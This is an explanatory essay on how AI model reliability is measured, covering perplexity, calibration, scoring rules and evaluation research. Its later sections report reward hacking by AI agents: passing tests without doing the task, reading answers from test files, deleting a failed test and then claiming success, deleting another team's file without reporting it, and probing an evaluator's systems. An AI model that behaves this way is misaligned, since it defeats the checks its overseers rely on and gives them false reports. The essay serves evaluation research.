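With a fixed target, measuring an error rate is mostly a matter of counting. If a hospital tests a classifier on 10,000 new cases with known answers, the share it gets wrong will be within about 1.4 percentage points of its true error rate, with 95% confidence. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions:

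√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) = 0.0136

The size of the network and the number of possible inputs make no difference. The test cases must be independent of the model and of each other, and the hospital's future patients must resemble those in the test cases.

Measuring a model's error rate does not depend on how the model learned. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, note that the task in the test can differ from the task in training, so 10,000 medical questions with known answers would measure a chatbot's error rate as precisely as a classifier's. Reliability is harder to measure for chatbots because people also use them for tasks that nobody has listed. A possible alternative to listing these tasks is to measure how well a model fits the whole distribution of text.

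### Ranking two models from a sample

In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) ask when a finite sample of real texts is enough to tell which of two models is better. They start with a measure of a model's distance from the true distribution, which is zero for a perfect match. They call the measure evaluable if some procedure almost always picks a model whose distance is at most c times the other's, plus a small error ε. The number of texts the procedure needs may depend on ε and on the acceptable risk of failure, but not on the models or the true distribution. If c is 1, the procedure almost always picks the better model or one whose distance is at most ε greater.

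Some measures compare a model's outputs with real texts using yes-or-no tests, such as whether a program runs correctly or whether an email has fewer than 100 words. The distance between the two is the largest gap, over a family of tests, between the share of real texts that pass and the share of outputs that pass. For a limited family, a tester can estimate this distance to any precision. With 1,000 tests chosen in advance, 10,000 real texts are enough, by the union bound, to estimate all 1,000 pass rates to within 2.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The tester can estimate the model's pass rates more precisely by generating more outputs.

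An infinite family of tests can also be limited in the relevant sense. The measure is its VC dimension, the largest number of texts from which the tests can pick out every possible subset. For example, the tests "fewer than n words", for every n, have a VC dimension of 1, because given two texts of different lengths, they can pick out both, neither or only the shorter, but never only the longer.

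If the family includes every possible test, precise estimates are impossible. One of the tests would check whether a text is among the 10,000 in the sample. Every text in the sample would pass, but almost no output from a perfect model would, so the measured gap would be close to 100% even though the true gap is zero.

Aiyer and colleagues show that a tester can still rank models in this case, but only to within a factor of 3. To compare two models, the tester can use only the test on which they differ most and pick the model whose pass rate is closer to that of the real texts. Suppose model A's pass rate is within 2 percentage points of the real texts' on every test, but the procedure picks model B. Ignoring sampling error, B must also be within 2 points on the chosen test, so A and B differ by at most 4 points there. They differ by no more than that on any other test, so B is within 6 points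 of the real texts on every test. No procedure can guarantee a factor below 3.

These measures score a model by how closely its output resembles real text, which is not always what a user wants. If 90% of the programs that people write run correctly, a model that fails as often as people do would score perfectly, while a model whose programs always run would be marked as 10 percentage points off.

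### When one rare document decides the result

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which pretraining lowers, is not evaluable for any factor c. Aiyer and colleagues prove this with two models that differ only on two rare types of document. The first model gives type A a probability of one in a million and type B a probability e^10,000,000 times smaller. The second model swaps these two probabilities.

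Suppose the first model matches the true distribution exactly, so its divergence is zero. The second model's error on type A adds 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10 to its divergence. But a test set of 10,000 documents has only a 1% chance of containing a document of type A. The other 99% of the time, both models give the test set the same probability, and a tester can only guess which is better.

Five million documents would very probably be enough in this case. But a document type with a probability of one in a billion and a factor of e^10,000,000,000 would also add 10 to the divergence, and would probably be missing from the larger test set. For a test set of any size, there is some pair of models whose divergence it would probably fail to reveal.

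A yes-or-no test would barely distinguish the two models, because their pass rates could differ by at most one in a million. Either model would suit someone who wants typical outputs, but the choice matters to someone who needs the model to handle documents of type A. That person has no practical way to tell which model they have without thinking of type A and testing it.

A factor of e^10,000,000 is unrealistic for most text, and developers can rule it out. If they mix 1% uniform random guessing into the predictions of a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, every token gets a probability of at least 0.0000002, which limits the loss to 15.4 per token. This raises the average loss by at most 0.01. With 10,000 independent documents, the measured loss per token is then within about 0.21 of the true value with 95% confidence, even in the worst case. The actual margin is usually much smaller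 because losses vary far less than this limit allows.

The general problem remains even if a measure ignores the size of the largest errors. Aiyer and colleagues also study the coverage profile, which is the share of real text whose probability a model underestimates by at least a chosen factor. Suppose the factor is 10 and a model gives a probability of 9.9% to a kind of text that makes up 99% of the real distribution. The model fails on 99% of text. If the true share were 98.9999%, the model would be off by slightly less than a factor of 10 and would not fail on any text, although no ordinary sample could distinguish the two cases. The measure can be evaluated if no text is too rare and no model comes too close to the cut-off.

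### What perplexity measures

The most common score for a base model is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) explains why perplexity is a reasonable way to compare models. When models are scored on the same text with the same tokens, a lower expected loss means a smaller divergence between the model's distribution and the text's. But the loss also includes the unpredictability of the text, which nobody knows exactly for English, so a perplexity of 20 doesn't show how far a model is from a perfect fit.

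The average over a test set can also miss the rare documents that matter most to the divergence. Aiyer and colleagues prove that perplexity can misrank models by the yes-or-no measure too. Suppose one model fits real text almost perfectly but assigns a probability near e^−10,000 to each document of a type that makes up one in a thousand documents. Another model produces nonsense half of the time and otherwise fits perfectly. The first model's loss per document rises by about 10 and the second's by only 0.69, so the second has the lower perplexity even though it is wrong half of the time. Perplexity ranks models correctly by this measure if at least one of them gives every text very nearly its true probability, but a test set can't confirm that.

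Perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Consider ten questions with two possible answers each. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it is right 90% of the time and has a perplexity of 1.74. Another gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two, so it is right only 80% of the time but has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 1.31. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off and conclude that perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate model. They also prove that if a standard transformer predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity.

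A single average can't show which abilities a model has lost. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested language models that had become less accurate after compression. Perplexity on general text ranked the models in the same order as their performance on financial classification tasks, but in the wrong order for questions about numbers, where a model with better perplexity did worse throughout. One compressed model kept much of its ability to classify but largely lost its ability to answer numerical questions.

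A variant called generative perplexity is much less trustworthy. Text diffusion models revise many words at once, which makes the probability of a whole text very hard to compute. Researchers therefore often generate texts with the model and measure how well another language model, usually GPT-2, predicts them. Franca and Tong built a generator that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order. It scored 19.6 (lower is better), compared with 20.7 for a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters and 17.1 for real text.

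A generator would get the best possible score on this measure by always writing the text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability. Researchers try to catch such failures by also measuring the variety of words within each text, but the list of common tokens had more variety than the diffusion model's output. The list clearly failed on measures that compare generated texts with real ones.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using ordinary perplexity to compare AI companies' models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of data. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that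 teaches a model to solve problems and be honest.

Training after pretraining makes a large difference to what models can do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared publicly released reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose over time, 52% as fast as the scores of the best publicly released reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for unreleased models. The index measures capability, so reliability may have changed at a different rate, but a base model's perplexity doesn't measure that change either.

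### Choosing tests restores a fixed target

Reliability can again be measured precisely on a limited set of tests, because someone has decided what counts as passing. In effect, the tester adds a fixed target after training. The resulting error rate applies only to what the tests cover, so a chatbot's score on medical questions is not an estimate of its error rate on legal ones.

Broad coverage takes a great deal of data. Suppose people use a chatbot for 1,000 kinds of request, and a developer tests it on 10 examples of each. If the mixture of requests matches real use, the estimate of the overall error rate is precise to about 1.4 percentage points, but the estimate for any single kind could be off by 43 points. Estimating the error rate for every kind to within 1.4 points would take 10 million examples, and these still wouldn't cover the new kinds of request that users would think of.

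Even a narrow test involves choices that affect what it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine ImageNet, whose main contest counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a model's five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks. An estimated 20% of the pictures have more than one plausible label. Chatbot tests involve a similar choice about how to score "I don't know", since a test that gives it no credit rewards guessing.

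When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet by following the original procedure, models scored about 11–14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in how the pictures were collected. The ranking of the models stayed the same, however, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that such benchmarks are better evidence of how models rank than of how often they will fail. A ranking helps a hospital choose a model, but the hospital also needs to know the failure rate.

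Claims about general abilities need even more support. Freiesleben and Zezulka would require a theory of legal reasoning, and test data that represents the behaviour the theory predicts, before anyone infers from a benchmark that a language model can reason about law. They think methods from psychological testing could help, but warn against simply giving models tests designed for people, partly because nobody knows whether models and people can be meaningfully compared.

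### Tests for medical models

These problems are pressing in medicine because hospitals are adopting foundation models, large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. Grote, Freiesleben and Berens (2024) argue in *Foundation models in healthcare require rethinking reliability* that such models need a new approach to reliability.

 

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) recommend robustness tests that reflect the task and its risks in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. According to UCSF's *New Research Calls for Stronger Safety Tests in Biomedical AI*, they reviewed more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that nearly a third had no robustness testing. A task-specific test gives a hospital a fixed target for its own use of a model, though a hospital with a different use would need another test.

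Some medical models predict by generating possible futures for a patient, one event at a time. In *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, Bedi, Fries and Shah suggest treating these outputs as simulations. They propose comparing predicted risks with actual frequencies, trying the model on very different groups of patients without retraining it, and checking whether it relies on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes.

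They would also report how often the model fails to finish a patient's timeline. Suppose it generates 100 timelines for one patient, 20 of them stop early, and 24 of the other 80 include a return to hospital. The estimated risk is 30% if the hospital ignores the unfinished timelines, and 24% if it counts them as showing no return.

### Judging generated data by its use

Generated data often has a definite purpose, such as training another model, and a tester can measure how well it serves that purpose. *Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026) proposes GUIDE, a procedure that starts from a named classification task, trains one classifier on real data and another on generated data, and compares their performance on real examples that neither has seen.

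GUIDE also measures how much generated data adds to the real data. Suppose a classifier scores 0.80 after training on one batch of real examples. Adding a second real batch raises its score to 0.84, while adding a generated batch of the same size instead raises it to 0.82. The generated batch produces half the gain of the real one, so its utility is 0.5. Two other scores measure how easily a classifier can tell generated examples from real ones, and how closely the two mix within each class.

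In one experiment, Simionescu and Costa replaced a growing share of the generated examples with copies of the training data. The resulting set mixed more closely with the real data but improved the classifier less. The copies would have scored higher on a measure based on resemblance alone. Scores based on classifier improvement still depend on the chosen task and classifier, so data that is useful for recognising tumours might be useless for estimating their size.

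### Uncertainty about what a model has learned

A single score also does not show how much the result depends on chance in training. In *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) trained 30 diffusion models at each of several network depths, changing only the random starting weights within each group. The data were points in eight clusters around a circle. They measured each model's precision, roughly how much of its output is realistic, and recall, roughly how much of the real data its output covers.

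Networks of medium depth gave the most consistent results, and smaller training sets led to more variation. This variation is a good reason not to judge a method by one training run, but Morales and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. Training 30 copies of a large language model would be extremely expensive, and the comparison requires samples from the distribution that the model is supposed to match.

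Physicists often have samples from the true distribution that a generative model should reproduce. Simulating how particles pass through a detector takes a lot of computation, so they train generative models to imitate the slow simulator. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) ask whether such a model distorts the true distribution, whether its stated uncertainties are accurate, and when it can provide more statistical information than its training sample. They contrast this with language, where even defining accuracy is difficult because there is no first-principles theory of text.

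Their last question matters because generated data can look more informative than it is. Suppose a slow simulation produces 10,000 events, of which 100 are of a rare type. Chance alone makes the estimated frequency of that type uncertain by about 10%. A generative model trained on these events could produce a million more, about 10,000 of them rare. If the model learned the frequency only from the original 100 rare events, the uncertainty is still about 10%, not the 1% that 10,000 independent rare events would give.

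Young-Jin Park and colleagues developed a way to estimate reliability for a particular input without knowing the right answer. They train several slightly different foundation models and compare how each one represents the input, according to MIT's *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* (2024). The representations are lists of numbers that can't be compared directly across models, so the researchers check which reference examples lie near the input in each model. If a new picture is close to the same reference pictures in every model, they treat its representation as reliable.

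Judging reliability by how much several trained models agree worked better than earlier methods on a range of classification tasks. Those tasks had known answers, so the researchers could check the method against a fixed target, and the results may not carry over to free-form writing. The method also requires training several large models. Models trained on the same data may agree because they share a mistake, and their agreement would then make the mistake harder to notice.

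## What happens when a fixed target is added after pretraining

Post-training gives a model fixed targets for at least some tasks by scoring its answers to the kinds of requests users make. It makes models more accurate on those tasks, but it can also make them overconfident, and a model can learn to meet a target without doing the intended task.

### Demonstrations, preferences and checkable answers

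The simplest target is a demonstration, which is a good answer that someone has written to a request. Training raises the probability of that answer. A model can also learn bad habits from demonstrations. If a demonstration gives the birthday of a person the model knows nothing about, the model can lower its loss by memorising the date or by becoming more likely to produce a date for any obscure person. This may explain a 2024 result that Kalai and colleagues cite, in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first and increased them later.

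Choosing the better of two answers is usually easier than writing one, so developers also collect people's preferences and train the reward model on them. It gives each answer a score r, so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The sigmoid function from logistic regression converts the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that people will prefer the first. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. The reward model that assigns the scores is an ordinary supervised model whose labels are people's choices. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly, so its target is a prediction of what people would prefer, which may differ from what is true.

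Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can be used for tasks where a program can check the answer. For example, the model attempts a maths problem many times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. This target covers only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning also receives a reward of 1.

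### Gains where the target applies

Feedback can remove mistakes that a base model copies from the web, such as the earlier one about Australia's capital. Suppose a base model says "Sydney" 30% of the time, and feedback gives "Canberra" a reward of 1 and "Sydney" a reward of 0. With the feedback loss described earlier and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model says "Sydney" about 0.002% of the time. Kalai and colleagues report that several post-training methods reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

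Human feedback makes a chatbot more accurate only if the raters' judgments are more accurate than the web text used in pretraining. Raters will probably notice when the chatbot names the wrong capital for a country, but they can't tell whether an obscure person's birthday is right. If they prefer a definite date to "I don't know", the reward model will learn that preference, and the chatbot will learn to guess.

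In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training a model on questions with checkable answers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter base model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering properly required facts from two particular paragraphs. A third of the questions included both, a third included one and a third included neither, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence.

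Training with a fixed target, in the form of rewards of 1 and 0, raised accuracy on such questions from 39.7% to 63.0%. Part of that gain may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form, since only an exact match counted as correct. The gain mostly did not carry over to six other datasets covering general knowledge, science and maths, where average accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%.

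### Overconfidence after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence of harm is the decline in GPT-4's calibration mentioned earlier. OpenAI showed this in a pair of 2023 charts based on the probabilities the model gave to the answers A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions.

Damani and colleagues studied the confidence that a model states in words, which matters more to most users. They sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its number of answers. A calibration error of 0.10 means that this average gap is 10 percentage points.

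| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward apparently made the model more confident on every kind of question. The base model's average confidence was at most about 93%, while the trained model's calibration errors match those of a model that gives 100% confidence for every answer. Such a model would have a gap of 0.37 if it were right 63% of the time, and 0.46 if it were right 53.9% of the time. The trained model's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Calibration error still fell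 on the task used for training, because accuracy there rose by more than confidence, but it rose on other tasks.

The right-or-wrong reward does not discourage this. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model had good evidence or guessed. The researchers asked this version of the model for its confidence only during testing.

The base model's poor score is consistent with the charts for GPT-4, which used the network's own probabilities. When someone asks a base model how sure it is and it writes "95%", that figure is just more text, and log loss trains the model to write what people would write there.

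### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues also trained a version of the model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. They subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward, so that a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer earns −q². Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model claims certainty, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of −0.4. If it states 30%, its average reward is

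0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of q = p. This reward rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

Log loss would not work here, although it too is lowest for true probabilities. A model that correctly stated 30% confidence would receive an average reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, but it could get 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. By this calculation, the wrong answer would get a higher reward whenever the model's best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem to log loss having no upper limit, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1.

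On the trained task, the calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On other tasks, calibration error was about half the base model's, but still large, averaging 21 percentage points. The researchers also tried a more traditional remedy, training a second network to predict whether the first one's answers were right, much as AlphaFold 3's confidence head does. This did nearly as well on calibration error, but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 on other tasks compared with 0.68 for the calibration reward. It also requires running two large networks.

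When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, the calibration reward lowered the error on maths from 0.26 to 0.10. They lowered it further by first fine-tuning the model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, but this version became much less accurate on other subjects. They suspect that fine-tuning made it forget some of what it had learned. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also rewards accurate confidence in the model's reasoning.

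These experiments used one fairly small model, and the reward requires questions with known answers. Good calibration also doesn't prevent false statements. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated. Many users would read the answer and ignore the stated confidence.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points for guessing and none for abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score even at 1%, so abstaining is never the best choice under this rule. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason hallucinations persist after post-training. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so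 the scoring rule affects a model even if no one trains it on the test.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. An answer that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard. But o4-mini was wrong 76.8% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its original score was lower only because it guessed less often.

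An old remedy from school exams is to take points off for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint of the paper misprints it as 2). A guess with a 30% chance of being right now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, while one with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.2.

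### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty suits every use. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A test can then reward a best guess on one question and caution on another, and a good model should do well on both.

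The researchers tried this on four leading models with the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the researchers' reported scores.

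| Model | Correct, without the check | Correct, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that wanted to rank high on a leaderboard that grades answers only as right or wrong would leave it out.

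Just stating the rule changed how the models behaved. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, mentioning the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised the scores further, to 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for Grok 4.

When the question said that errors carried no penalty, the check also improved all four scores by one or two percentage points. This result is less impressive because the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better answer when its answers disagreed instead of abstaining.

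The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. They evidently overestimated their chances of being right.

The main weakness of open rubrics is that people seldom tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to be careful when a question states a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a method that reduces hallucinations, but it did not test whether training under such rules makes models more careful in ordinary use.

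### How often current models guess

One of the best models of late 2026 still guesses often. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures the share of a model's failures on factual questions that are wrong answers rather than abstentions. This rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two models in the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same calculation for the SimpleQA results above gives 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini.

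A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 100 gives 59 wrong answers, while one that answers 300 correctly and guesses on 11% of the other 700 gives 77. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the company's test, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

Learning more can make it harder for a model to abstain correctly. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

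### Passing the test without doing the task

Adding a fixed target creates the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a developer might reward a model for writing a list-sorting program that passes three tests. The model can earn the full reward with a program that prints the expected outputs for those three lists but can't sort anything. Pretraining doesn't have this problem, because its loss compares the model's predictions with existing text and doesn't check whether a task was completed.

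Reinforcement learning favors cheating more when tasks are harder. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, 1% of a model's attempts are cheats that always pass the tests, and 20% of its honest attempts pass. With the feedback loss from earlier and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model cheats about 5% of the time. If only 0.1% of honest attempts pass, that figure rises to about 91%. The loss rewards all passing attempts equally, so cheats make up a larger share of them when honest successes are rarer. The unreliable proof checker described earlier has the same problem when correct proofs are rare.

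Cheating can make a model look far more capable than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files.

The most extensive recent comparison is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) cheat on ordinary work in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that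 another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in every model it examined. In its tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, within stated limits. Over 475 runs per model, cheating rates included 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In one case, where a setup mistake had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing system, and set off a security alert.

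Such behaviour is hard to catch by asking models about it. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half of the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. AISI used another language model to look for cheating, and treats the measured rates as minimum estimates because that monitor may have missed some cases.

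Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

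Serious cases seem to be less common in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. For example, one agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the conversion was complete. However, real tasks are harder to judge than tests, and this study covered different models and defined misconduct differently.

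Gray Swan's 0.8% cheating rate is itself a score on a fixed set of 25 scenarios, and a model can follow the rules in those scenarios and still misjudge what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but it is compatible with the low cheating rate.

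### What differences between products can show

Neither the range from 0.8% to 62.8% nor the rates of guessing isolate the effect of training objectives, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data, post-training data and the instructions their developers give them. Companies rarely publish these details. Even Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released within a week of each other, had very different cheating rates.

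AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and inferred that training methods substantially influence cheating. That is plausible, but the finding doesn't show which part of training matters. All of these products have presumably had some training against fixed targets, so the low rates suggest that such training doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating.

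Damani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the objective because they trained each version from the same base model on the same questions and changed the reward. A similar test for cheating would train copies of one base model with different rewards and run them all through the same scenarios. Gray Swan and AISI compared finished products, so their results can help someone choose a model but can't show how much of the difference between models comes from their training objectives.
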